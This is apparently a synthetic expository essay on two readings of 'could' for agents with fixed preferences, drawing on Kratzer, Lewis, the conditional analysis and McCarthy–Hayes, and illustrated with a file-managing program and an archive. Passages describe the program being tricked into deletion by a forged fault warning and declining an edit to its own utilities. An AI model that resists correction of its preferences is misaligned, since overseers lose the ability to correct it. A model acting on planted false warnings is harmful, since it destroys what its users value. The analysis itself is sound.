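# Ability claims about AI systems with fixed preferences: could if willing and could given its preferences

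## Two meanings of "it could do that"

An ability claim is a statement that a person or thing can do something, for example that a pianist can play a certain sonata or that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could break into a bank's network. Such claims are common in discussions of AI because the people who build, test and regulate AI systems have to reason about things the systems have not done and may never do. But the claims are ambiguous. "The system could delete those records" may mean that the system has the access and skill to delete them, and so would succeed if it wanted to. Or it may mean that the system, given what it actually wants, would delete them in some circumstances that might come up.

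The ambiguity rarely causes much trouble with people, because their wants change. Someone who could sell her house if she wanted to may well want to by spring. It causes more trouble with an agent whose preferences are fixed. ("Agent" covers anything that selects actions by how it ranks their results, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Fixed preferences are a ranking of outcomes that does not change over the period in question.) Such an agent may have everything it needs to delete the records and yet leave them alone in every situation that anyone expects it to meet. "It could delete them" is then true if it means "could if willing" and false if it means "could given its preferences". An argument that switches between the two meanings can go from a true premise to a false conclusion without an obvious error.

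### Possibility relative to facts

Much of the modern work on "can" goes back to the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argued that words for possibility and necessity express a relation to some body of facts. Relative to those facts, a thing must happen if it follows logically from them, and it can happen if it is compatible with them. Speakers can say which facts they have in mind, but they seldom do. Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Special Topics in Linguistics*, sets out some of Kratzer's examples for students: John must have been the murderer in view of the available evidence, must go to jail in view of what the law provides, and must sneeze in view of the present state of his nose. On Kratzer's account, these are uses of one word "must", not three words that sound alike, and the conversation determines which facts are relevant.

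The philosopher David Lewis had made much the same proposal a year earlier, in a paper on time travel. His example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it, but Lewis could, in the sense that nothing about his larynx or nervous system prevented it. He had never learned the language, though, so he couldn't have worked as an interpreter in Helsinki. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not relative to those facts together with the facts about his training. Both statements are true, and an argument goes wrong only if it starts with the smaller set of facts and ends with the larger one.

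*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) restates the idea in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one world that matches ours in the relevant facts. Which facts are relevant varies a great deal. In one of Schwarz's examples, Charley, a trained pianist, is on an Arctic expedition with no piano. He can play the piano if we hold fixed only his training, but not if we also hold fixed his surroundings. A broken arm may or may not count as a relevant fact. Even someone who has never had lessons "can play the piano" if the question is which instruments a certain disability would allow him to take up.

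Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes Lewis's "compatible" to mean *logically* compatible, and on that reading the Finnish example fails. A man who has never learned Finnish could still speak it without contradiction, since he might make the right noises by a fluke. The obvious repair is to hold fixed some general truths about how untrained people speak, along with his lack of training. Similarly, a statement of what a program prefers excludes an action only in combination with facts about how the program gets from its preferences to what it does.

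### The definitions

Decision theory, the study of choice, supplies the vocabulary for that step. A preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A choice rule determines which option the agent takes, given its utilities and its beliefs about what each option would lead to. The simplest rule is to take the option that scores highest. Saying that a program "wants" or "values" a result need only mean that its utility function gives the result a high number, and doesn't imply that the program has feelings.

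With these terms the two readings come out as follows.

> A system *could-if-willing* do X in a given situation when it would succeed at X, and not by luck, if it wanted to do X and acted on that want with the equipment, skills, information and surroundings it has there.

> A system *could-given-preferences* do X, over a stated range of situations, if, with its actual preferences and choice rule, it does X in at least one of those situations.

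Let c(u, s, b) be what the agent does when it has utilities u, is in situation s and holds beliefs b. The could-given-preferences claim is true if, with the agent's actual u, c(u, s, b) = X for some s and b in the range. The could-if-willing claim is true if the agent does X, and not by luck, when s and b stay the same but u is replaced by a utility function that puts doing X above everything else.

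Could-if-willing is close to the conditional analysis of ability in philosophy, the view that being able to do something just means that you would do it if you tried. The definition includes the words "not by luck" because of a case that Schwarz discusses. Maisy stands in front of a locked safe and does not know the combination. She can dial the right digits, but she does not know which ones they are. Schwarz thinks "Maisy can open the safe" has two senses. She can open it "effectively", because there is something she can do that amounts to opening it, but not "transparently", because she does not know what that something is. Could-if-willing requires the transparent kind of ability. Otherwise, any program that produces text would satisfy it far too easily. A program that can print every string of eight characters can print your eight-character password, but it does not follow that it could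 log in to your account.

Schwarz uses moral judgement to motivate a notion of ability that ignores what the agent wants. When we ask what somebody ought to have done, we count as open to him whatever he would have done had he been differently motivated, with some limits on which changes of motive are fair to consider. A man who watches his neighbour drown because he does not care could still have thrown the rope, and his not caring is no excuse. That seems right for blame, but a forecaster who ignores his not caring discards about the most useful evidence of what he will do at the next drowning.

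What a system could do under the could-given-preferences definition depends heavily on the stated range of situations, which is easy to overlook. If the range holds a single, fully specified situation, and the choice rule always gives the same answer to the same inputs, then the system could do only what it will do there. If the range includes every imaginable situation, even those in which someone has arranged for terrible things to happen unless the system does X, then there is hardly anything the system could not do. A useful claim needs a stated range between these extremes.

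### A program and an archive

Suppose a program manages an office's files. Each morning it has three options, and it always takes the one it values most. It assigns a value of 10 to filing a report, 0 to doing nothing, and −5 to deleting the archive, so it files the report.

The program could have deleted the archive if willing, because it has permission, the command is one line long, and it would have run that command had deletion been at the top of its ranking. Given its preferences, it could not have deleted the archive, at least over the range of ordinary mornings like this one, since 10 beats −5 on each of them. It could not have printed a house on either reading, so long as the range includes only mornings on which it has its present equipment. It has no connection to any machine that pours concrete, and no change to its utilities would alter that.

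Saying that the program "can't" delete the archive and "can't" print a house omits a difference between the two. Someone with access to the utility function could make the program delete the archive by editing a single number, but no such edit would make it print a house.

The program scores each action by its outcomes: 10 for a filed report, −5 for the loss of the archive, and 25 for saving the office's other records from destruction. On an ordinary day those other records are in no danger, so the 25 doesn't affect any action's score. But suppose that one day a fault in the archive starts to spread, and only deleting the archive will stop it. Deletion now scores −5 + 25 = 20, while filing the report still scores 10. There is time for only one action, so the program deletes the archive.

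The agent's utility function and choice rule are the same as they were the day before, but an agent with fixed preferences can behave differently when its circumstances change. "It would never delete the archive" was true of mornings without a spreading fault and false of mornings with one, so anyone who says "never" about an agent like this has to say which situations the claim covers. A log of a thousand quiet mornings is decent evidence about the next quiet morning, but an operator can learn very little from it about a morning with a spreading fault unless he also knows the number 25.

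The program's preferences are fixed in the sense that its ranking of outcomes stays the same, even though it ranked filing above deleting yesterday and ranks deleting above filing today. "Preference" could instead refer to a ranking of actions, in which case the program's preferences did change, but then hardly anything would have fixed preferences. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm, and it would be odd to say that its setting had changed.

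A false belief that the situation has changed can also lead the program to delete the archive. Suppose the archive is sound, but a faulty monitoring tool sends a warning that the archive is about to wreck everything else. If the program believes the warning, it calculates a value of 20 for deletion and goes ahead. The actual result is worth −5 by its own scoring, which is worse than if it had filed the report. The program used its preferences to choose, but the false belief led it to act against them.

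The belief need not be certain either. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add the results to get the action's expected utility. If the program gives probability p to the warning being correct, deletion has an expected utility of −5 + 25p, which exceeds 10 when p is above 0.6. At p = 0.5, the program files its report as usual. At p = 0.7, deletion has an expected utility of 12.5, so the program deletes the archive. The range attached to "would never" therefore has to cover what the system might come to believe as well as what might be true, including beliefs based on false information that someone deliberately gives it.

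The false warning also shows how to fit preferences into Kratzer's framework. Could-given-preferences holds the preferences fixed as a fact about how the agent works, without assuming that the agent gets what it prefers. In her later work, Kratzer made modal words what the encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* calls "doubly relative". They depend on a set of possible worlds and on an ordering of those worlds by how well they satisfy, say, a law or a goal. Schwarz uses this to explain the parent who says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children." The parent is physically able to come, but the worlds in which he comes are not among the best by the standard he has in mind. Ranking worlds by the program's utilities in the same way would imply that it "can't" delete the archive, because no top-ranked world contains the deletion. That is the wrong answer on the morning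 of the false warning, when the program deletes the archive even though the best world by its own scores is one in which it files the report.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between wants and means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains it with a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve because every prerequisite is in place. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but still has the general one, because she has learned to serve and has done it many times.

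What separates the two cases is opportunity. The player at the line might be sulking and have no intention of serving, and she would have the specific ability all the same. Likewise, if the office suspends the program's permission to delete files for an hour, the program loses its specific ability to delete the archive, keeps the general one, and has the same preferences throughout. Give the permission back and it has both abilities again, and on an ordinary morning it still files the report. Its preferences explain why it does not delete the archive, but on this way of talking they do not take away an ability of either kind. (Whether an agent's own psychology can ever take one away is a matter of dispute.)

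General abilities also vary in range. The same encyclopedia entry reports Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which an agent can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and local ones, which it can exercise only in a narrow range. A player who can serve only in still air, on a good court and without distractions has a rather local general ability, as does a program that can delete archives only when they are unencrypted. This range concerns obstacles to success, whereas the range in a could-given-preferences claim concerns circumstances that would change the choice. A careful statement about the office program would give both ranges by saying that it can delete any unencrypted archive but will do so only if it puts the chance of a spreading fault above 60 per cent.

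The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Kadri Vihvelin, who separates narrow abilities, which depend only on how the agent is built, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. The distinction is useful for software because people copy it. Two identical copies of the office program have the same narrow abilities and the same preferences, but if one runs on a machine with no archive, it lacks the wide ability to delete an archive.

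### Two other things people mean

Sometimes "it could delete the archive" means only that, for all the speaker knows, the program might do it. A new employee who has never seen the program's utility function might say it in this sense. Linguists call this the epistemic use of "could", and it is also the use in "in view of the evidence, John could be the murderer". The facts held fixed are the speaker's information. An engineer who has read the utility function and checked that nothing is wrong with the archive or the monitoring tool can say at the same time that the program could not delete anything this morning, and neither speaker is mistaken. Once the engineer shows the new employee the utility function and the test results, the employee's "could" is no longer true, even though the program hasn't changed.

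People most easily confuse the epistemic use with could-given-preferences when the preferences are fixed but unknown. Suppose the employee thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the archive's loss counts for +15 with the program rather than −5. She then has good reason to worry, and may say that the program could delete the archive on an ordinary morning. She means that she may be wrong about the program's actual preferences, not that some situation would lead it, with those preferences, to delete the archive. More facts about the program would settle her doubt, but not whether a real fault will spread next month.

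"The program could delete the archive" may also mean that somebody could use the program to delete the archive, for instance by borrowing its login. The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what a thing offers to those who act on it. For example, an apple can be eaten and a trail can be walked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes affordances from abilities, which belong to agents and relate them to actions. If a clerk deletes the archive with the program's login, the relevant ability and preferences are the clerk's. Likewise, what users can do with a trained AI model is a separate question from what the model would do if its own preferences were different.

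The two claims are not always separate. A clerk with no login to borrow might instead send the program a forged fault warning. The program then deletes the archive, following its own choice rule and preferences, and the clerk has used the program to delete it. "Someone could do it by using the system" is then true because the program could do it given its preferences, over a range of situations that includes forged warnings.

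## Is an agent able to do what it cannot want to do?

Could-if-willing is very close to the conditional analysis, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried (or chose, or wanted) to. Objections to the analysis may therefore apply to the definition too. The most serious one concerns people who would succeed if they tried, but whose own minds prevent them from trying. An agent with fixed preferences seems similar to these people, because it would delete the archive if it wanted to, but its preferences will not change.

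### Hume, Moore and a missed putt

The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and thought that everyone who is not in chains has it. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to. Both men wanted to show that people can act otherwise than they do even if earlier causes determine every act. A conditional suits that purpose because "She would have stood up if she had chosen to" may be true even if her choice to stay seated was inevitable. Many later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do some things without first choosing to do them (Kittle 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*).

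The conditional analysis fits most everyday judgements, including some that are hard to explain on the simpler view that "can" means "is compatible with the facts". *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits a dartboard. She asks to take her parent's turn, saying she can hit the bullseye. A bullseye is compatible with the facts about her arm and the board, since she might be lucky, but nobody would accept her claim. Susie can, however, say the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", although she is very unlikely ever to do so. The analysis explains the difference because she would say the sentence if she tried, but might miss the bullseye if she tried to hit it.

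J. L. Austin's "Ifs and Cans" (1956, in his *Philosophical Papers*, 1961) describes a case on which the analysis seems too strict. A good golfer misses a short putt and is annoyed with himself because he believes he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. If he is right that he could have holed it, he had the ability without satisfying the conditional.

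One reply is that the analysis covers only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on this occasion, and that he kept his general ability to sink short putts. But then it is hard to see why he kicks himself, since he isn't annoyed about putts in general. Another reply is to add "and nothing interferes" to the conditional. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, objects that no list of interferences is ever complete, and that without a list the condition is trivial, since anyone does what she intends when nothing stops her.

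On the simple form of Jaster's own "success view", someone has the ability to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. A golfer who would sink nine out of ten such putts has the ability even though she missed this one. What counts as high enough depends on the conversation. A darts player who hits the bullseye once in a hundred throws is not usually "able to hit it", but she may be if the question is whether it is within her range at all. The words "would succeed, and not by luck" in the definition of could-if-willing are best read in the same way, so that a single failed attempt does not refute the claim.

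### The red sweets

Keith Lehrer's 1968 example against the conditional analysis involves a man who never tries, unlike Austin's golfer, who tries and fails. A host offers Larry (the name is a later addition) a bowl of small red sweets. Larry has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he is unable to touch one. Roderick Chisholm made much the same objection at about the same time.

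1. If Larry tried to take a red sweet, he would take one.
2. Because of his aversion, Larry cannot try to take one.
3. Larry can take one only by trying to.
4. So Larry cannot take one.
5. But according to the conditional analysis, premise 1 is all it takes for Larry to be able to take one.

Steps 4 and 5 conflict, so an agent can satisfy the conditional and still lack the ability. The objection does not depend on whether earlier causes determine everything people do, so people on both sides of the free will debate have had to take it seriously.

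Premise 1 is open to doubt. Larry's arm works, but one might expect that if he tried to take a sweet, he would freeze with his hand over the bowl. Mandelkern and colleagues have some doubts about the premise for this reason, though they are happy to grant it. The argument for it relies on the standard theory of such conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this theory, we find out what would happen if Larry tried by looking at the possible world most like ours in which he does try. Since his aversion prevents him from trying, he doesn't have it in that world, and he takes a sweet without difficulty.

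In Jaster's starker case, a woman in a coma cannot raise her arm, but in the nearest world where she intends to raise it, she is awake and does so. Replacing "intends" with "tries", "chooses" or "wants" doesn't help, because a coma prevents those too.

A defender might answer that Larry has the non-psychological ability to take a sweet and lacks only the psychological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this answer and replies that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include both. That is a problem for an analysis of the ordinary notion. Could-if-willing is a stipulated reading of "could", so it need not match ordinary usage, but it must still give a definite answer about Larry.

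### What the repairs imply about Larry

Donald Davidson thought the problem was the verb in the "if" clause. If the clause mentions something a person does, such as trying or choosing, one can always ask whether she can do that. He therefore replaced the action with desires and beliefs. On his account, someone can do a thing intentionally if she would do it given desires and beliefs that made it the rational thing to do. Larry satisfies this condition too. If he desired a red sweet and believed that reaching into the bowl was a way to get one, he would eat one. But he is incapable of having that desire, so Davidson's change only shifts the question from whether Larry can try to whether he can want to.

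Chisholm's 1967 repair adds a second condition, that nothing at the time is a sufficient cause of the person's not trying. Larry fails it if his aversion is such a cause, which is the right result. Kittle shows that in other cases the condition counts some acts as in a person's power when they are not. Unknown to Kasumi, there is a 0.01 per cent chance that somebody will ring in five minutes to say she has won a car. The call never comes. She meets both conditions, because nothing made it certain that she would not accept the prize and she would have got it if she had tried, but accepting it was never in her power. For an agent whose choice rule always gives the same answer to the same inputs, Chisholm's condition excludes too much. On an ordinary morning, the office program's scores are a sufficient cause of its filing the report rather than deleting the archive or doing nothing, so filing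 the report would be the only thing in its power.

Michael Fara replaced the conditional with a disposition. A disposition can be present even when the matching conditional is false. For example, a crystal glass packed in styrofoam is fragile, although it would not break if somebody struck it. For Fara, someone is able to do a thing in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. This account handles the golfer well. Larry is a harder case, because his aversion comes before the trying and seems to leave the link between trying and taking intact. Fara argues that his account gives the right answer in such cases, but Randolph Clarke doubts it. Clarke also objects more generally that if something I do not control would stop me from using a capacity, it isn't up to me whether I use it, and we ask about people's abilities to find out what is up to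 them.

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but restrict it to actions that are *practically available*. On their "act conditional analysis", someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that she would do the thing if she tried that action. Roughly, an action is practically available if, given what she knows, she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing the thing or of not doing it. Larry could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so that action isn't available to him, and on this analysis he cannot take one even if premise 1 is true.

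The same restriction also explains a much weaker "can't". John declines Ann's dinner invitation by saying, "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." He has no phobia of dinners and no duty to see the film. Mandelkern and colleagues think that what he says can be true, because he has decided against dinner and people should stick to their decisions. But if Ann replies that of course he is able to come, since he need only skip the film, her reply is true. So the analysis allows either answer about someone who is merely unwilling, depending on whether the speakers treat his decision as open.

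Kittle replies that a man can have a phobia without knowing it. Suppose Larry has never seen a red sweet before. He thinks it over, reasonably decides to take one, and then finds that he cannot try. Taking a sweet was practically available to him, so the act conditional analysis wrongly implies that he could take one. Kittle then generalises this into a dilemma. In the most plausible versions of the analysis, trying to do something is simply acting with that aim, not a separate, earlier event. An extra condition about what a person can try therefore either gives a wrong account of being able to act, in which case counterexamples like Larry's will recur, or gives a correct one, in which case the conditional is redundant. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, similarly object that the recent conditional theories presuppose the ability to perform basic actions,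 and they suspect that no such theory will succeed.

Jaster explicitly accepts the lesson of Larry's case, that being able to do something requires being able to form the intention to do it. A conditional analysis cannot account for this requirement. It would have to explain "she can intend to leave" as "she would intend to leave if she intended to intend to leave", which is circular or starts a regress. Given this requirement, Larry lacks the ability because he cannot form the intention.

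This requirement is close to a could-given-preferences claim. An agent can form an intention if its actual psychology produces that intention in at least one of some range of situations. If that is right, the ordinary notion of ability draws on both readings. It covers whether the agent would succeed if it acted on the want, which is a matter of competence, and whether the agent as it is could come to have the want. The answer to the second question depends on the range of situations, which speakers seldom state.

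### The man who would do it for 1,000 dollars

The office program can take Larry's place in the argument. It would delete the archive if deletion were at the top of its ranking. But its ranking is fixed, so deletion cannot move to the top, and the program does only what is at the top. On this argument, the program therefore cannot delete the archive. Since the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to archives, it would also follow that no agent with fixed preferences is able to do anything except what it does.

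This argument uses "ranking" first for outcomes and then for actions, but only the program's ranking of outcomes is fixed. On the morning of the spreading fault, that ranking made deletion the top-ranked action, so the program can come to favour deleting the archive even though it cannot come to value losing it.

The argument fails even for ordinary mornings, when no fault is spreading and the program knows it, because it would also imply that people are unable to do things they plainly can do. Suppose Tom dislikes eating a red sweet about as much as he dislikes losing 200 dollars. He would refuse to eat one for 100 dollars but would eat one for 1,000. On a day when nobody offers him anything, his tastes ensure that he leaves the bowl of sweets alone, but it would be absurd to say that he was unable to take one.

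A utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, resembles Tom in this respect. There is usually some condition under which it would do what it now refuses to do. For the office program, the condition is a probability above 0.6 that the archive is about to destroy the other records.

The program would choose deletion in some situations, but this is only evidence that it can delete. Suppose it gave the other records a value of 12 instead of 25. Deletion would then score at most −5 + 12 = 7, even if the program were certain of the fault, so filing the report, which scores 10, would always win. No situation built out of these outcomes would lead the program to choose deletion. But its permissions and the command would be the same, and it would be strange if lowering one number took away its ability to run that command.

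Larry's case is different because his aversion can stop him even when he thinks that taking the sweet would be best. If someone offers him 1,000 dollars to take it, he may want the money, know that the sweet is harmless, and still be unable to reach into the bowl. His actions then no longer follow from how he ranks the results. A utility maximiser cannot be in that position, because its acts follow its ranking by definition.

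The office program would resemble Larry if it had a filter that removed deletion from its list of options before scoring them. On the morning of the spreading fault, deletion would have scored 20, but with deletion filtered out, the program would file its report, which scores 10. It would still file the report if the value of deletion were raised to a million.

Larry's other choices can show whether he has an aversion to eating red sweets or is, as an economist might argue, a maximiser for whom eating one is as bad as losing a billion dollars. His refusals fit both explanations, and no offer he ever receives will distinguish them. Suppose he is offered 1,000 dollars to eat a red sweet, and a chemist sells a pill for 300 dollars that removes the aversion. Larry buys the pill, eats the sweet and gains 700 dollars. A maximiser who ranked eating a red sweet a billion dollars below everything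 else would refuse the pill, because it would lead him to eat one.

The programs differ in the same way. If the ordinary office program were offered an edit that raised the value of losing the archive from −5 to 30, it would decline. The edit would lead it to delete the archive, which by its scores before the edit is worth −5, while filing is worth 10. On the morning of the spreading fault, the program with the filter would give up as much as 10 points to have the filter removed.

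The pill is less useful for telling Larry from Tom, because Tom would also buy it if it were cheap enough. Tom minds the taste, and perhaps Larry minds the panic. If so, how bad the panic must be before "he won't" becomes "he can't" is a matter of degree. Schwarz, who lets only some changes of motive count, raises this question about people with a severe fear of spiders and leaves it open. There may be no sharp line for people, but the difficulty does not arise for the office program, which only scores results and has no panic to avoid.

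An unwilling agent is also unable, then, when it would still not do the thing if its ranking favoured it. The formula for could-if-willing gives this answer if one changes only the utilities and not the machinery that turns them into behaviour. The philosophers' conditional is instead evaluated at the nearest world in which Larry tries, where he has lost his phobia as well as his reluctance. If we change only Larry's ranking, he keeps the phobia and leaves the sweets alone, so he could not take one if willing. Tom and the office program could do what they refuse to do. This test requires "acted on that want" in the definition to describe something the agent's own machinery does, rather than something we assume. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which parts of a mind belong to the ranking and which to the machinery. In a program with an explicit utility function one can inspect the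 code, but with people it takes evidence such as how they respond to offers and pills.

### "I can do no other"

Some refusals come from the agent's preference ranking itself, and no offer would change them. The usual example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told the assembly that wanted him to recant, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Harry Frankfurt called this kind of constraint *volitional necessity*. A person cares about something so much that he cannot bring himself to act against it. Unlike an addict who hates his craving, he doesn't want to be able to act otherwise. Bernard Williams wrote of *moral incapacity*, in which someone thinks about what to do and concludes that she can't do a certain thing. On his account, this conclusion is partly a discovery about what sort of person she is.

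Luther would not have recanted for money, nor would he have taken a pill to quiet his conscience. He is like the program that gives the other records a value of 12, not like Larry. By the test just given, he could have recanted if willing, but given his preferences he could not have recanted in any situation that he or his judges had in mind.

One of Frankfurt's own examples is harder to classify. A mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes she finds that she can't do it. Like Larry, she acts against her considered judgement. But if she would refuse a pill that made it easy to hand the child over, it is more likely that her judgement had left out how much she cared about keeping the child, and that she found this out when the time came. If she would take the pill gladly, her case is closer to a phobia.

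There are good reasons to call these refusals inabilities. People say "I can't" in such cases, and they mean it. Mandelkern and colleagues suspect that philosophers' talk of practical necessity belongs with phrases like "I cannot but", which on their analysis are true when someone does the thing whichever available action she tries. If recanting was not among the actions that Luther could reasonably decide on, he could not but refuse. Schwarz's reason for treating phobias as limits also seems to apply to Luther. There is little point in advising a person with severe arachnophobia to pick up a spider, because the fear does not respond to reasons, and there was evidently little point in advising Luther to recant. A utility maximiser's ranking of outcomes may be even less responsive to reasons. The office program will act on the information that the archive is about to destroy the other records,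 but no argument that the archive doesn't matter will change the −5.

But people admire Luther for refusing, and nobody admires Larry for leaving the sweets alone, which would be hard to explain if both were simply unable to do otherwise. Not caring also doesn't excuse the man who watches his neighbour drown. The comparison with phobias also ignores which reasons fail to have an effect. Larry can accept every reason for taking the sweet and still not take it, whereas the office program acts on every reason that bears on the outcomes it values and is indifferent to other outcomes.

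Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, notes that it sounds contradictory to say that someone is unable to hit the dartboard on this throw but will hit it by luck. Saying that an agent is unable to do something thus implies that it will not do it. This holds for a man trying to lift a piano that is too heavy for him, since no lie will enable him to lift it. Refusals that come from caring do not support so strong a claim, because they depend on what the agent believes. A woman who could never betray her friend may betray him unknowingly if someone lies to her about who is asking where he is, and a forged warning is enough to make the office program delete an archive that it values.

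On balance, these refusals are better described as unwillingness that nothing in the stated range of situations would overcome. This is stronger than "he won't" and keeps most of what people mean by "I can't", without implying that the agent lacks the means.

The hardest case for this verdict is Jaster's example of a thoroughly brainwashed cult follower. Jaster thinks the woman clearly cannot leave. But she may still act according to her preferences, and she would certainly refuse a pill that made her want to go. Somebody overrode what she used to want, and "she can't leave" partly expresses a complaint about that, whereas the office program never had earlier preferences to override. This explains why "can't" seems so natural in her case, but it does not show that her present state of mind differs from Luther's in the way that Larry's does. She could leave if willing, provided that the gate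 is open and she has the bus fare. Given her preferences, she could not leave in any range of situations that the cult's leaders permit. Her family needs to know both facts, because if they know only that she "can't leave", they may assume that something physical is stopping her.

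## What "could" means for a deterministic program

A deterministic program always gives the same output when it starts from the same state with the same input. If an engineer restored the office program to its state at eight o'clock on an ordinary morning and ran it a thousand times, it would file the report every time. On each run it would compare three options, but it would never carry out the other two. It seems odd to say that the program chooses among three things it could do, since from that state it will always file the report.

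Philosophers discuss a version of this puzzle in debates about free will. Programmers met a more practical version when writing programs that plan. Such a program has to determine which actions it can take, and if it determined that it could take only one, it would have no alternatives to compare.

### Cutting the wires

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave an early answer in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an exact sense of "can" that would let a program show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

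They picture the world as a set of simple machines joined by wires. Each machine has a state, which determines the signals it sends out. At every tick of a clock, its present state and incoming signals determine its next state. The starting states therefore fix everything that follows.

To find out what one of these machines can do, McCarthy and Hayes disconnect its output wires and use them to send outside signals to the rest of the system. The machine *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually put the whole system into a state that meets it, even if the machine would not have sent that sequence itself.

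The worked example has three machines, each holding a whole number that starts at 0. Machine 1 adds 1 to its number at every tick. It sends the signal 2 while its number is 0, and the signal 1 after that. Machine 2 adds to its number whatever machine 1 sends, plus twice whatever machine 3 sends. Machine 3's number stays at 0, and it sends 0.

| Time | Machine 1 holds | Machine 1 sends | Machine 3 sends | Machine 2 holds |
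|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Machine 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and never holds 1, but machine 1 can make it hold 1. If we cut machine 1's wire and feed in a 1 at time 0 instead of a 2, machine 2 goes from 0 to 1. Machine 3 can't do the same. If we cut machine 3's wire instead, machine 1 still sends a 2 at time 0, so machine 2 holds at least 2 from the next tick on, because its number never goes down. McCarthy (2000) returned to the example three decades later and wrote that machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1 "but won't".

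The office program is in the same position as machine 1. If we cut its output wires on an ordinary morning and send the deletion command along them, the archive disappears, but no sequence of signals along those wires would print a house.

Because of the cut, what an agent can do on this definition depends, as McCarthy puts it, on its environment and not on its internal structure. Suppose the office replaced its program with one that values the archive above all else, or one that only sends the same greeting all day. As long as the new program has the same wires, it "can" do exactly the same things as the old one. A claim of this kind therefore carries no information about the program's preferences. It also carries none about skill or knowledge, which makes it weaker than could-if-willing.

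McCarthy and Hayes also had to define "can" for systems that receive signals from outside. They offered two definitions and did not know which was better. Under the first, a machine can reach a goal if a single sequence of outputs reaches it whatever signals arrive. Under the second, the outputs may depend on the signals, so it is enough that *some* machine in its place would always reach the goal. Suppose a door shows a new code on a screen each morning and allows one attempt. No fixed sequence of digits opens the door every morning, so the program can't open it under the first definition. A machine that copied the digits from the screen would always succeed, so the program can open it under the second, even if it has no code for reading a screen.

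### Where to make the cut

The definition gives some silly results when applied to people, and McCarthy and Hayes use them to show that where we make the cut matters. If we cut at a man's joints and supply the movements ourselves, he can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would carry him over it. If we cut where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't jump over the building, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

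They therefore imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the man's knowledge and tries to carry out the decisions. With the cut just after this organ, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it. If somebody reads him the digits and asks whether he could dial those, the answer is yes. This cut comes closest to could-if-willing, which also leaves skills and information unchanged and does not count a lucky guess.

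The office program with a filter removes deletion from its list of options before scoring them. Whether it can delete the archive depends on where we cut. If we cut at the output wires and send the commands ourselves, it can, because nothing blocks a delete command. If we replace only its ranking and leave the rest connected, it can't, because the filter still removes deletion. The example of Larry and his red sweets raised the question of which parts of a mind belong to the ranking and which to the machinery, and that is a question about where to cut.

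Cutting at the organ of will still does not account for the "cannot" in "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings." The speaker has the physical ability, knowledge and plans she needs to leave without saying goodbye. She "cannot" because of what she cares about, which the cut has disconnected. McCarthy and Hayes remark that one could try narrower and narrower senses of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, which would make the word useless. They do not think there is a single best sense. Could-given-preferences avoids that extreme because it depends on what the agent does when it receives different signals, with its internal connections left intact.

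The answer also depends on how one divides the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a meeting and groups all the heads into one machine and all the bodies into another. A second Martian, who sees separate people, can reply that each head interacts far more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will continue to do so after the meeting ends. They add a counting argument that very few systems split into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system that splits this way once is unlikely to do so in a second way. This supports dividing the meeting into people, but the right division is often less clear for software. Suppose a separate tool checks every command before it runs and would block one that deletes the archive. Then "the system can delete the archive" may be true of the program and the tool together but false of the program alone.

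### A theory with two futures inside a theory with one

Machine 1 "can" do something it won't, but it doesn't choose, because it doesn't compare anything. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes the two-part mechanism a machine needs in order to choose. The first part works out the available actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the preferred consequences and carries it out.

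McCarthy's smallest example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he has more money. He has two available actions, one that would leave him with two million dollars and another that would leave him with one million. The statements about what each action leads to do not determine which one he takes, so by themselves they allow two possible futures. If we add the rule that John does whatever leads to the result he prefers, the only remaining future is the one in which he takes the two million.

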